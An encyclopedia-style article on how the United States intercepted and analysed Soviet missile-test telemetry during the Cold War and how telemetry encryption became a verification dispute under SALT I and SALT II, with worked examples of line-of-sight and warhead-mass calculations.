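# Missile-test telemetry intercepts and the SALT II dispute over telemetry encryption

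## What is missile telemetry, and how did it enter arms control?

Missile telemetry is the stream of measurements that instruments aboard a missile take in flight and that a transmitter sends by radio to the missile's own engineers on the ground. During the Cold War the United States listened in on Soviet missile tests, at first to learn what the missiles could do and later also to check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to arms-control agreements. Intelligence services called this telemetry intelligence, or TELINT. (The newer American term is foreign instrumentation signals intelligence.)

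Intercepting telemetry became a diplomatic issue in the 1970s because a country can encrypt its telemetry, scrambling it so that an outsider without the secret key learns very little from the signal. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. The treaty permitted encryption in general but forbade it wherever it impeded verification of compliance. Washington and Moscow spent the following years disagreeing about which encryption impeded verification.

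### Why the measurements travel by radio

A test missile flies only once, and its remains land far from the people who built it. They still need to know whether the engine ran at the right pressure and, if the missile blew up after ninety seconds, why. *Telemetry Analysis*, a 1964 article by the CIA missile specialist Brandwein, explains that a cable connects the missile to the launch pad until lift-off. After that, the designers depend on radio.

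Sensors on the missile convert pressures, temperatures and flow rates into electrical signals. The missile's transmitter combines these into one broadcast with a separate channel for each measurement, and ground stations along the flight path relay it to a control centre. In Brandwein's day, the engineers there read each channel as a line on a long strip of paper. They had a key showing which measurement each line represented, and calibrations for converting its height into actual units. An eavesdropper gets the broadcast but not the key or the calibrations. Even the early signals carried a fair amount of data. *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard 2004), a history for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, gives 16 and 48 channels for the first two Soviet types that American posts recorded.

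A missile does not strictly have to transmit its test data, since a recorder on board could store it. Robinson's *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a trade-press report from the SALT II years, claimed that the Soviet Union was developing such a system, with tapes that would parachute to earth. But the data cannot be read until someone finds the recorder intact. Bernard points out that the people running a test also want the data live, for instance to decide whether to destroy a missile that has strayed off course.

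The cost of using radio is that the signal reaches everyone in range. The first Soviet missile telemetry that Americans recorded, in June 1956, was at 61 MHz, in a band that television stations also used. A listener needed a suitable antenna and receiver, the right frequency, and a line of sight to the missile. Line of sight was the hard part, since waves at such frequencies travel more or less straight while the Earth curves away beneath them. Ignoring refraction, a ground station can see a missile at height $h$ out to a distance of about

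$$d \approx \sqrt{2Rh}$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius, roughly 6,370 km. With the missile at 10 km this comes to about 360 km, and at 100 km to about 1,100 km. So a post outside Soviet territory would normally miss the start of a flight and pick the missile up as it climbed. Brandwein confirms that this was the usual experience. American posts heard a missile on its pad only on the rare occasions when atmospheric conditions guided the signal along the Earth's surface.

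### One flight in three phases

The weapons at issue are ballistic missiles, rockets whose engines burn for a few minutes before the payload coasts to its target under gravity. They include submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land and, in Bernard's classification, fly more than 5,500 km. Their engineers want different information at different stages of the flight.

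The boost phase is the powered part of the flight. In Brandwein's example, the first stage burns for 100 seconds, the missile coasts for five, and the second stage burns for another 145. Small "vernier" engines then run for ten seconds to adjust the final speed, and at 270 seconds retrorockets separate the empty rocket body from the payload. Telemetry from these four and a half minutes records how the rocket itself performs. The channels carry acceleration, thrust-chamber pressure, the pressures on either side of the fuel pumps, turbine speed, the level of liquid in the tanks, and vibration. Brandwein rates acceleration along the missile's length as the most useful of these to an outside analyst.

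Boost performance also determines throw-weight, which arms controllers cared about a great deal. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver after its main stages burn out: the re-entry vehicles (which carry the warheads back through the atmosphere), the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys or other aids to penetrating defences. A missile with a large throw-weight can carry one very heavy warhead or many lighter ones.

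Next, the missile releases its re-entry vehicles. In Brandwein's example this happens only once, because there is a single payload. The process is much more complicated for a missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which carries several re-entry vehicles on a last powered section, the post-boost vehicle. After the main engines stop, this section turns, corrects its speed, releases one re-entry vehicle toward its target, and then manoeuvres again for the next. Its builders need to know its speed and orientation at each release very exactly, because over intercontinental range an error of one metre per second can move the point of impact by kilometres. Guidance and acceleration readings are a natural source of this information, and in principle an eavesdropper could also use them to count the releases.

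In the last phase, each re-entry vehicle enters the atmosphere at several kilometres per second, and engineers want to know how hot it gets, how quickly it slows, and whether its contents survive. How quickly it slows depends on its weight relative to its drag, expressed as a coefficient called beta. A vehicle with a high beta keeps its speed deep into the atmosphere. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history that draws on declassified files, missile re-entry vehicles tended to have high betas, while the capsules that returned film from American spy satellites had low betas and slowed down early.

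Re-entry happens at the far end of the flight, so recording telemetry from it requires different listening posts. Soviet ICBMs launched from the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan came down on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific side of the country. Bernard recounts that an American post on Shemya Island, Alaska, first recorded telemetry from one of these missiles on 30 January 1958.

### Checking a treaty without inspectors

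By the late 1960s both governments were considering limits on these missiles but had not agreed to let inspectors onto each other's territory. A State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* mentions "intensive research" into ways of verifying an agreement without such access. The solution was for each side to watch the other with the satellites, radars and listening posts it already had. Diplomats called this equipment national technical means.

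The phrase is vague, and Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, thinks the vagueness was probably intentional. The Space Review's account of the American side supports this. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American spy satellites, did not want the government to admit to having any. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite used only to verify treaties. Nobody took up his proposal, and the euphemism let the government refer to its spy satellites without acknowledging them.

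American confidence rested mostly on photographs. CORONA satellites had been returning film since 1960, and by 1968 an intelligence report could state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. Some of this confidence was excessive, and one NRO officer wrote of the need to "temper the optimism" of the people preparing the negotiations. Photographs show silos under construction clearly, but they reveal much less about how many re-entry vehicles a missile can release or how heavy a payload it can carry.

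In October 1969, a month before the talks opened in Helsinki, an NRO captain, John Meceda, reported on the American group studying verification. The group's summary report included a requirement to control throw-weight, but Meceda noted that it didn't indicate how anyone would verify this. He also reported that the group saw a need for a better definition of a ban on the "suppression of telemetry". American officials were considering a demand that the Soviet Union not alter its telemetry to make it harder to understand, but telemetry was absent from what the two sides eventually signed.

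### The rules of 1972

Richard Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement, which people usually mean by "SALT I", froze the number of launchers for the missiles themselves. Article XII of the first and Article V of the second (the text is in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*) contain the same three rules:

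1. Each side uses its national technical means to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".
2. Neither side interferes with the other's national technical means when they operate in that manner.
3. Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" of compliance with the agreement. This does not oblige anyone to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

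For complaints, the ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance in private.

The first two rules already left some room for argument, because they protect only monitoring that is consistent with international law and the agreements do not list which activities qualify. The United States had wanted to put on record that existing practices were lawful, but in February 1972 the Soviet delegation signalled that it would answer any such statement by declaring the article adequate as it stood. In a memorandum, the NRO speculated that without an agreed interpretation the Soviets might one day challenge satellites, or ground stations in third countries. Many of the posts that intercepted telemetry were in third countries.

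The third rule is the one that matters for encryption. Neither text contains the word "telemetry", but there is a decent case that the rule covered telemetry encryption anyway. Encrypting a signal that a country used to send in clear is a very deliberate form of concealment, and the exemption for current practices lists construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, but not testing.

The case against is at least as strong, because the rule bans only concealment that impedes the checking of the agreement's own provisions. The Interim Agreement's provisions were about launchers. They banned new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 and the conversion of launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, and they capped SLBM launchers and modern missile submarines. Satellites can photograph most of these. Nothing in the agreement limited throw-weight or the number of re-entry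 vehicles on a missile, so it is hard to name a provision that encrypting a flight test would have made harder to check. The drafting history also supports this reading. When the idea of a concealment rule came up informally in late 1970, the discussion was about departures from established practices of "construction and building".

The ABM Treaty is a harder case because it also forbade testing other missiles "in an ABM mode", and telemetry could well help show whether a test had done that. In August 1972 Lew Allen, the Air Force general in charge of the NRO's West Coast office, saw a different problem. He reasoned that if the Soviet Union developed a missile defence under cover of an ordinary anti-aircraft missile, it could withhold telemetry from the tests and the United States would have "no opportunity to protest", because operational tests of anti-aircraft missiles often used no telemetry.

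American officials were unsure how the treaty they had signed applied to telemetry. In July 1972 Brandwein, who wrote the telemetry article, learned that the US Air Force planned to encrypt the telemetry of all its own missile tests by 1974. He reported this to Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, and wrote that he was "really worried" (Brandwein 1972, *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*). An attached message raised the question of whether the plan might violate the third paragraph of Article XII. The note does not settle the legal question, and the Air Force may simply not have thought about the treaty. But it is good evidence that the status of telemetry was still unsettled two months after the signing, and that the first encryption programme to raise the issue inside the CIA was American.

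### From the first intercept to the end of New START

The SALT II talks opened in November 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, the talks produced limits on characteristics that become apparent in missile tests, which is why SALT II, unlike its predecessors, explicitly addressed telemetry. The dates below for the early intercepts come from Bernard, and those for SALT II come from the Federation.

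| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June 1956 | American listeners at Sinop, Turkey, record telemetry from a Soviet short-range missile, their first success |
| 21 August 1957 | The Soviet Union successfully tests its first ICBM, the R-7 |
| 30 January 1958 | The post on Shemya records re-entry telemetry from a Soviet ICBM |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks begin in Helsinki |
| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement |
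| November 1974 | Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agree at Vladivostok on the framework of SALT II, including a limit of 1,320 MIRVed systems on each side |
| 1979 | The United States loses its listening posts in northern Iran |
| 18 June 1979 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II, with its rule on encryption |
| 3 January 1980 | After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asks the Senate to delay the treaty; it never ratifies it, though both governments say they will observe the terms |
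| 1984–1985 | Ronald Reagan declares that the Soviet Union has violated its commitment to observe SALT II |
| 26 May 1986 | Reagan announces that the SALT limits will no longer guide American decisions on strategic forces |
| 31 July 1991 | The two countries sign START, under which they exchange tapes of their telemetry |
| February 2026 | New START, the 2010 successor to START, expires |

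## How was telemetry intercepted and turned into facts about a missile?

Americans needed a lot of equipment and a fair amount of guesswork to turn a pressure gauge's reading on a Soviet missile into an estimate of the missile's performance. The missile sent the reading in a radio signal along with many others. A distant antenna had to pick up the signal and a recorder had to put it on tape, and then someone had to work out which line on the paper printout came from which gauge. Bernard's history, which he wrote for the NSA in 2004 and a declassification panel released in 2021, covers much of this process.

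### Many readings on one signal

Bernard reproduces a drawing of a missile with about twenty of these gauges, called transducers, on the tanks, pump inlets, valves, combustion chambers and autopilot. In the first Soviet signals that Americans recorded, the transmitter sent each channel in turn, using a scheme called pulse-position modulation.

Each channel gets a short time slot, and the transmitter sends one pulse in it. The reading determines where in the slot the pulse falls, so an early pulse might mean low pressure and a late one high pressure. After the last channel, the cycle starts again. A listener who can find the start of the cycle can sort the pulses by channel and plot each channel as a line.

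German rocket scientists who came home from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s reported that Soviet engineers might be using Messina I, the nine-channel telemetry system of the wartime V-2 rocket. The first two Soviet signals did derive from German designs. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* points out that the United States had captured V-2s with the same telemetry equipment. Later signals used Soviet designs, which American analysts had to work out without a captured example.

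### Sinop, Shemya and the tape recorder

In late 1954 the CIA's electronic-intelligence branch argued that existing sites in Turkey could probably pick up signals from missile tests at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet range north of the Caspian Sea. Its chief supported this with calculations in January 1955. But the Army listeners who began searching from Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, that summer had orders to look for the missile's radio guidance signal rather than its telemetry. They expected the signal at 605 MHz and had set their receivers for frequency modulation. William Perry, then an engineer at a California electronics laboratory and much later Secretary of Defense, studied the German reports and thought amplitude modulation more likely.

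On 20 June 1956, Sinop recorded telemetry from an SS-1 short-range missile at 61 MHz, with 16 channels and amplitude modulation. A second signal, with 48 channels, appeared on 20 July. Bernard says the guidance signal was never found.

A listening station on Shemya Island, Alaska, made the first recording of an ICBM's re-entry telemetry on 30 January 1958. An Army sergeant named Clampett had assembled the station from whatever he could find and put it in an unused building, where it had been running since 1956. His colleagues called it Fort Clampett. After the recording, the Army's contractor got the job of building proper equipment for the purpose.

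Finding a signal was difficult when the listeners did not know its exact frequency in advance. They used wideband antennas and receivers whose motor-driven tuning swept back and forth across a band. Ordinary recorders were too slow to record the signals they found.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that a 48-channel transmitter samples every channel 100 times a second. That makes 4,800 slots a second, each about 208 microseconds long. A recorder with bandwidth $B$ smears the edge of a pulse over a time of roughly

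$$t \approx \frac{0.35}{B}$$

With a bandwidth of 15 kHz, which is good enough for music, the smear is about 23 microseconds, or 11 per cent of the slot. The pulse's position in the slot gives the reading, so much of the detail is lost. At 100 kHz the smear drops to 3.5 microseconds, less than 2 per cent of the slot.

The recorders that could do this came partly from work funded by the singer Bing Crosby, who wanted to record his weekly radio programme instead of performing it live. He paid for work on German tape technology, some of it at Ampex. By 1950 his engineers and Ampex could record 100 kHz on a single track by running the tape at 60 inches a second. A later Crosby machine recorded 14 tracks of 1,000 kHz each and used up a reel in fifteen to twenty minutes. Crosby sold this business to 3M in 1957, and according to Bernard, 3M and Ampex remained the main suppliers of recorders for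 telemetry interception for the next twenty-five years.

### Where the listeners had to be

By 1959 the United States was using ground sites in Turkey, Iran, Pakistan, Japan and Alaska, as well as several aircraft, to intercept telemetry, but coverage was still patchy. Bernard lists telemetry from 91 Soviet missile and space events that year, of which 71 were intermediate-range missiles or vertical shots and only 15 were ICBM launches.

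The main obstacle was the horizon. A listener in an aircraft at height $h_a$ can hear a missile from farther away than one on the ground, because the formula for line of sight gains a second term:

$$d \approx \sqrt{2Rh} + \sqrt{2Rh_a}$$

A U-2 spy plane at 21 km can receive telemetry from a missile that has climbed to 10 km at a distance of up to about 870 km, compared with about 360 km for a receiver on the ground. This longer range helps explain why the U-2 was the aircraft that captured the early part of a flight. In 1959, according to The Space Review, a U-2 flew along the Soviet-Iranian border and picked up telemetry from the first stage of an ICBM. The modified B-47 bombers that the Air Force also used couldn't do this for launches from Tyuratam.

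Aircraft over the Pacific monitored the final part of the missiles' flight. From 1961, four converted Navy bombers flew from Shemya to monitor missiles coming down on Kamchatka. Navy crews flew the planes, and Army operators ran the telemetry equipment. By 1968, the Air Force was using three larger aircraft, known as COBRA BALL, for similar work, with telemetry receivers and optical sensors.

When the Soviet Union fired missiles to full range, into the open ocean, the best place to listen was a ship near the target. In *The PONY EXPRESS*, Borgerson describes doing this in the early 1970s as an officer aboard two small destroyer escorts based at Pearl Harbor. The Soviet Union usually announced a closed area in advance, and Soviet ships carrying tracking instruments sailed out to it. Shortly before a launch, those ships formed a cross with its long axis along the missile's flight path, and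 the American ship moved into the middle.

The operators had only a few minutes to find the signal, recognise it by its sound in the headphones and its shape on an oscilloscope, and tune it in. They lost it again during re-entry, when hot ionised gas forms around the vehicle and blocks radio for a minute or two. Borgerson says getting the signal back afterwards was critical, because some of the most interesting telemetry came at the very end. He trained his crew by broadcasting a fake Soviet signal at very low power from a spare antenna and switching it off for a minute to imitate the blackout.

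The hardware was less impressive than the skill. These ships rolled so badly that the motors for aiming one antenna usually failed before the ship arrived, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, which hosts the memoir. Much of the telemetry recorded on one mission came from a simple antenna that received signals from all directions, which Borgerson had climbed the mast to repair.

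To intercept telemetry from beyond the horizon, the United States launched four small satellites called PUNDIT between 1963 and 1965. One failed to reach orbit. The others collected little telemetry because they flew too low to spend long over any one test range and, when they were in position, picked up too many other transmissions. Two successors, launched in 1967 and 1969 with filters to remove those transmissions, reportedly did better.

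The larger improvement came from the CIA's RHYOLITE satellites, first launched in 1970. A satellite in a very high orbit can monitor a test range nearly all the time, and The Space Review says that RHYOLITE could gather signals even from missiles still on their pads. According to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, the satellites recorded the launch and the middle of the flight but did poorly on re-entry. Ships and aircraft near the target were therefore still needed to collect re-entry signals.

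Another proposal, which needed no satellites, was to fire rockets or gun projectiles that would release caesium clouds in the upper atmosphere to reflect telemetry from Kapustin Yar over the horizon. The United States dropped the idea because launching rockets so close to the Soviet border would have been provocative.

### DEFSMAC and the growing number of launches

Aircraft needed hours to reach their stations and ships needed days, so both depended on advance warning of a test. That warning often came from other intercepted communications, such as increased radio traffic around the launch site, or from the departure of Soviet tracking ships.

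At first nobody was in charge of passing on these warnings. Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and NSA programmes overlapped, and Bernard recalls in *The Defense Special Missile and Astronautics Center* that defence officials often received more reports on an event than there were collectors. Each report covered only part of the event, and some contradicted one another.

The Defense Department set up DEFSMAC, the centre named in that title, to fix this. According to *In the Forefront of Foreign Missile and Space Intelligence* (Bernard, 2012), a directive of 27 April 1964 created it out of an NSA centre dating from 1958. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency ran it together at NSA headquarters in Maryland. A watch on duty day and night alerted the collectors to coming launches, coordinated their work, and sent out a first report with an initial assessment. DEFSMAC owned no antennas, ships or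 aircraft, but the organisations that did were instructed to follow its guidance when time was short.

DEFSMAC specialised in speed, while other missile-intelligence centres wrote the detailed finished studies, according to the National Security Archive's *Intelligence Center Tracks Missile Launches Worldwide 24/7*. DEFSMAC's account of events stood until those centres finished their slower work.

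DEFSMAC recorded 174 Soviet missile launches in 1964 and 1,045 in 1978, according to figures that The Space Review takes from the second part of Bernard's history. This six-fold increase is a limited guide to the arms race in long-range missiles, because launches of ICBMs and SLBMs only a little more than doubled, from 48 to 108, and made up about a tenth of the total by 1978. Some of the growth may also reflect better detection, since DEFSMAC could count only the launches that some collector had noticed.

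### From tape to labelled measurements

In the late 1960s, a large collection site did some of the sorting before anything reached the United States. The ANDERS station on Shemya had four large horn antennas under a protective dome that could automatically track a missile or satellite by the signal it transmitted. Receivers on the floor below passed the signal to oscilloscopes, where an operator checked the tuning, and to demodulators, which converted it into a form that could be recorded on tape.

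The tapes went to an NSA processing centre, which recovered the separate channels, a step called demultiplexing. At first this took special-purpose equipment for each kind of signal, but the NSA later moved more of the work to computers. From the early 1980s to the end of the Cold War, a system called RISSMAN did it, often around the clock, with custom hardware feeding general-purpose computers. The NSA then sent the measurements on for analysis. Station HYPO's *SIGINT Data Processing and Exploitation* lists the CIA and the Air Force and Army missile-intelligence organisations among the recipients.

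At this stage an analyst had a set of lines with no names and no units. Bernard quotes a member of the NSA's research organisation who called the raw data "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented". The analyst also needed to know which test the recording came from and what that test was for, since a missile with a new engine might carry quite different instruments from one with a new guidance system.

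The analyst starts with the shape of each line. Bernard gives some typical shapes: a flat line, such as a fuel level when the missile is using no fuel; a sudden step, as when a heater switches on; a steady slope, as from a battery running down; and a continuous curve, as from a moving control surface. Several instruments could produce any of these, so the analyst compares the lines with each other and with the events of the flight. In the example flight in Brandwein's article, the first stage burns for 100 seconds and the second lights five seconds later. A line that is high for exactly those 100 seconds and then drops sharply probably belongs to the first stage's engine, and one that rises at 105 seconds probably belongs to the second's.

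Acceleration has a more distinctive shape. An accelerometer aboard a missile does not register gravity, so above most of the atmosphere it measures thrust divided by mass. If the thrust $F$ is steady and the engine burns propellant at a constant rate $r$ from a starting mass $m_0$, then

$$a(t) = \frac{F}{m_0 - rt} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{1}{a(t)} = \frac{m_0 - rt}{F}$$

The acceleration rises ever more steeply, but its reciprocal is a straight line, so a trace whose reciprocal is straight is quite likely to be acceleration. Even without units, the trace can show how much mass the missile has lost. If it is three times as high at the end of the burn as at the start, the missile has lost two-thirds of its mass. The analyst needs to know where zero is on the trace to make this comparison, and can find it from a coasting period between stages, when the engines are off and an accelerometer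 reads nearly zero.

The analyst needs separate data, such as a radar track of the missile, to convert the height of the acceleration trace into metres per second squared. The radar track shows how much the missile's speed changed between two moments. The analyst corrects that change for gravity and divides it by the area under the trace over the same interval to get the scale.

### Estimating the mass of a re-entry vehicle

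The same relation between thrust, mass and acceleration can show what a missile with several warheads is releasing. The numbers here are invented. A post-boost vehicle has an engine with a steady thrust of 10,000 newtons. Its acceleration channel reads 2.00 m/s², and then jumps to 2.22 m/s² as a re-entry vehicle comes off. The engine is pushing just as hard as before, so the remaining mass must be smaller:

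$$\Delta m = F\left(\frac{1}{a_1} - \frac{1}{a_2}\right) = 10{,}000\left(\frac{1}{2.00} - \frac{1}{2.22}\right) \approx 495 \text{ kg}$$

The post-boost vehicle weighed 5,000 kg before the release and about 4,505 kg after it, so the re-entry vehicle weighed about 500 kg. If the post-boost vehicle releases two more of the same weight, its acceleration jumps to about 2.49 and then to about 2.85 m/s², so an analyst can count the releases by counting the jumps. The jumps get bigger because each re-entry vehicle is a larger share of the remaining mass.

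Burning fuel also makes the vehicle lighter, but it does so gradually, so its effect is easy to tell apart from that of a release. With a typical exhaust speed of 3,000 m/s, this engine would burn about 3.3 kg of propellant a second, which would raise the acceleration from 2.00 to 2.01 m/s² over ten seconds. If the engine shuts down for the release, the analyst can compare the readings before and after the shutdown, as long as the engine restarts at the same thrust.

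The estimate is sensitive to small errors because it is a small difference between two large masses. If each acceleration reading could be off by up to 0.01 m/s², or about half a per cent, the answer could be anywhere from 450 to 541 kg. The estimate is also proportional to thrust, so if the real thrust is 10 per cent lower than the analyst thinks, the real mass is too. The analyst has to estimate thrust from evidence such as the pressure in the combustion chamber and the likely size of the nozzle.

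One result does not depend on the thrust. The re-entry vehicle's share of the total mass is

$$1 - \frac{a_1}{a_2} = 1 - \frac{2.00}{2.22} \approx 9.9\%$$

This requires knowing only the zero of the trace, not its scale or the thrust. An analyst could therefore be fairly confident that a missile had released three equal objects but rather unsure how much each weighed. A light decoy would be harder to detect, because releasing one of 5 kg would change the acceleration by only 0.002 m/s², which could easily be lost in the noise. SALT II set limits on both the number of warheads and the weight a missile can deliver, which is why such calculations came to have diplomatic consequences.

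### What remains if the channel is encrypted

If the Soviet Union encrypts the acceleration channel, the series of jumps turns into apparently random pulses. But a country can encrypt only some channels, and the unencrypted ones still help. Chamber pressure shows when the engine is running and roughly how hard, and the tank level shows how fast it is using fuel. These channels don't show how much the vehicle accelerates in response to the thrust, which analysts need to know to calculate its mass.

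In principle a radar can measure the response from outside. American radars had been observing Soviet tests since 1955, when the Air Force installed one at Diyarbakir in Turkey. Another followed on Shemya a few years later, and in 1982 the ship *Observation Island* entered service with a precision missile-tracking radar. But the change is small. An extra 0.22 m/s² for ten seconds adds 2.2 m/s to the vehicle's speed and moves it 11 metres from where it would otherwise have been. Only a very precise radar could detect that, and it would need a line of sight to the vehicle during the releases.

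A radar near the impact area can much more easily count the objects as they come down. It can also measure how quickly each one slows in the atmosphere, which depends on its weight relative to its drag. Optical sensors can record the glow. But these sensors detect everything the missile has released, including decoys and debris, and a good decoy looks like a warhead from outside. Telemetry came from instruments inside the missile, which the engineers had no reason to fool.

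An encrypted transmission can also reveal how the missile is moving. If it has a steady carrier wave, its frequency shifts as the transmitter moves towards or away from the listener, just as the pitch of a passing siren does, and encrypting the contents doesn't prevent this. At 200 MHz, a change of 3 m/s along the line of sight shifts the frequency by 2 Hz. Whether this is enough to be useful depends on how stable the transmitter is. Missiles also carried radio beacons for their own side's tracking stations, and Bernard believes that the station at Sinop intercepted one as early as 1957. So despite encryption, an outsider would still have a fairly good idea of where the missile went, but would know much less about what was happening inside it.

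Losing the open channels would probably have hurt American analysts' work a good deal, since they relied on combining sources. In his later account of Cold War telemetry work, Bernard writes that no single kind of sensor could answer the questions people were asking, and that analysts needed several kinds of data together to determine a weapon's true performance. Losing one source also makes the others harder to interpret. For instance, analysts can use a radar track to calibrate an acceleration trace, but they lose that use of the radar data if they can't get the trace.

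### What open telemetry could not settle

Even unencrypted telemetry left some basic questions open. By the end of 1958 the United States had recorded telemetry from about 130 Soviet missile and space events. In May 1959 the Air Force brought almost fifty specialists to Inglewood, California, to discuss what they knew about Soviet ballistic missiles. A key question was still whether the longer-range missiles steered by radio commands from the ground or by inertial guidance, which uses onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers. The specialists concluded that they needed much more data.

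The guidance signal that Sinop had failed to find might have helped, but not finding it proved little. Bernard offers three explanations: the missile may have been below the horizon when it used the signal, the signal may have been too weak, or the Soviet engineers may not have been using that system. Only the last would have revealed anything about Soviet missiles.

Accuracy is particularly hard to infer from telemetry. Suppose an accelerometer in an inertial guidance system reads 0.001 m/s² too low. After a 300-second burn, the missile is travelling 0.3 m/s too fast, which at intercontinental range is enough to shift the point of impact by hundreds of metres. The telemetry would not reveal the error, because it contains the same faulty reading that the guidance system uses. An outsider could instead look at where the re-entry vehicle landed, but would then have to know where the Soviet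 engineers had been aiming.

Telemetry was a better guide to the pace of a programme. In the late 1950s American officials argued about a "missile gap", the fear that the Soviet Union already had hundreds of ICBMs. According to The Space Review, the telemetry indicated a missile still in development and a fairly measured test programme. This was correct, but telemetry alone could not rule out that the listeners were missing launches, which was entirely plausible in 1959. Satellite photographs settled the argument by showing that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs, and documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supported this conclusion.

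## Which SALT II limits could be checked through telemetry?

The Interim Agreement of 1972 was meant to limit the size of missiles by limiting the size of their silos, which satellites could photograph. But the Soviet Union fit a much larger missile, the SS-19, into a slightly enlarged silo built for the older SS-11. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), concluded that this had got around the safeguard against heavy missiles that American negotiators thought they had won.

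SALT II limited missiles as well as their launchers. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified history written for the NSA, calls telemetry "critical to verification" of the treaty. The NSA's role in processing telemetry may have given its historian a reason to rate it highly. But the treaty's wording supports his claim for one group of limits, those on a missile's weight and its behavior in flight.

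### What photographs could check

The treaty, printed with its agreed interpretations in *SALT II Text* (1979), limited each side to a combined 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, and to 2,250 from January 1981. Within that total, at most 1,320 could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, at most 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles of any kind, and at most 820 could be MIRVed ICBMs. For missiles on land and in submarines, the treaty counted launchers. *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, seemed unsure whether the Soviet Union had to build up to these numbers.

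Satellite photographs were well suited to checking the overall total. Silos and missile submarines are large and take a long time to build, so satellites have many chances to photograph them. The treaty also banned additional fixed ICBM launchers and forbade enlarging a silo's internal volume by more than 32 per cent.

SALT II's rules for counting bombers relied on features that a camera could see. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type was excluded from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

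Some promises were hard to check by either method. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce the SS-16, an ICBM closely related to the medium-range SS-20, or the SS-16's third stage. A test flight would reveal a third stage, but the Soviet Union could build one indoors and never fly it.

### Counting warheads inside a closed silo

Photographs could not show how many re-entry vehicles each missile carried, so the treaty counted missiles by type. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even one carrying a single warhead. Similarly, once a launcher had contained or launched a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted as MIRV launchers, except those for testing and training.

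Under this rule, a missile's classification depended on how its type had been flight-tested, so no one had to check what was inside hundreds of closed silos. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had each been tested both with one re-entry vehicle and with several, so every missile of these types counted as having several.

Telemetry helps because whether re-entry vehicles are "independently targetable" depends on what happens in flight. Under the treaty, they qualify if a dispensing mechanism manoeuvres after separating from the booster and sends them to separate aim points on unrelated trajectories. Re-entry vehicles that are only scattered around one target do not qualify. Guidance and acceleration readings can show the manoeuvres between releases, while radar can show only the resulting tracks.

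The rule worked less well where the launcher type was in doubt. According to Johnson, the Soviet Union began putting missiles without MIRVs into fields near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, and the United States insisted on counting every missile there as MIRVed. Soviet negotiators replied that a satellite could identify the MIRVed missiles by a distinctive domed antenna. The American negotiator, Ralph Earle, then revealed that the United States had seen MIRVed missiles launched elsewhere in the Soviet Union without that antenna.

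This was a strong reply because it showed that the absence of an antenna proved nothing. The final treaty counts all ICBM launchers in the two areas as MIRVed. This meant that neither side had to find a better way to tell the silos apart, but the Soviet Union had to use part of its MIRV allowance on missiles that may have carried one warhead each.

The treaty also capped the number of re-entry vehicles on each existing type of ICBM at the most that type had carried in any test before May 1979. The cap was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. No submarine-launched missile could carry more than fourteen.

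A country could try to evade a cap on re-entry vehicles per missile by practising extra releases during tests. For example, an SS-18 could release ten re-entry vehicles and then make two more aiming manoeuvres without releasing anything. A radar near the impact area would detect only ten objects, although the engineers had practised releasing twelve. The treaty therefore limited the number of release procedures, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". To check this limit, an outsider has to observe the post-boost vehicle's manoeuvres, which its telemetry describes directly.

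Telemetry could not show how many re-entry vehicles a deployed missile carried. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and promised in the treaty to keep to three. Soviet listeners could check whether later tests kept to three, but they had no comparable way to check the missiles in American silos. The treaty's caps on re-entry vehicles therefore relied on the assumption that a country wouldn't trust an arrangement of warheads it had never flight-tested.

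### Weighing a missile from outside

Three of the treaty's ceilings applied to both launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) and throw-weight. An ICBM that exceeded the heaviest existing light ICBM in either weight counted as heavy. New ICBMs could not exceed the heaviest existing heavy ICBM in either weight, and submarine-launched missiles could not exceed the heaviest light ICBM.

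The treaty names the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM and the SS-18 as the heaviest heavy one, but gives neither missile's weight, so the United States had to estimate the ceilings as well as the weights of the missiles it was comparing with them.

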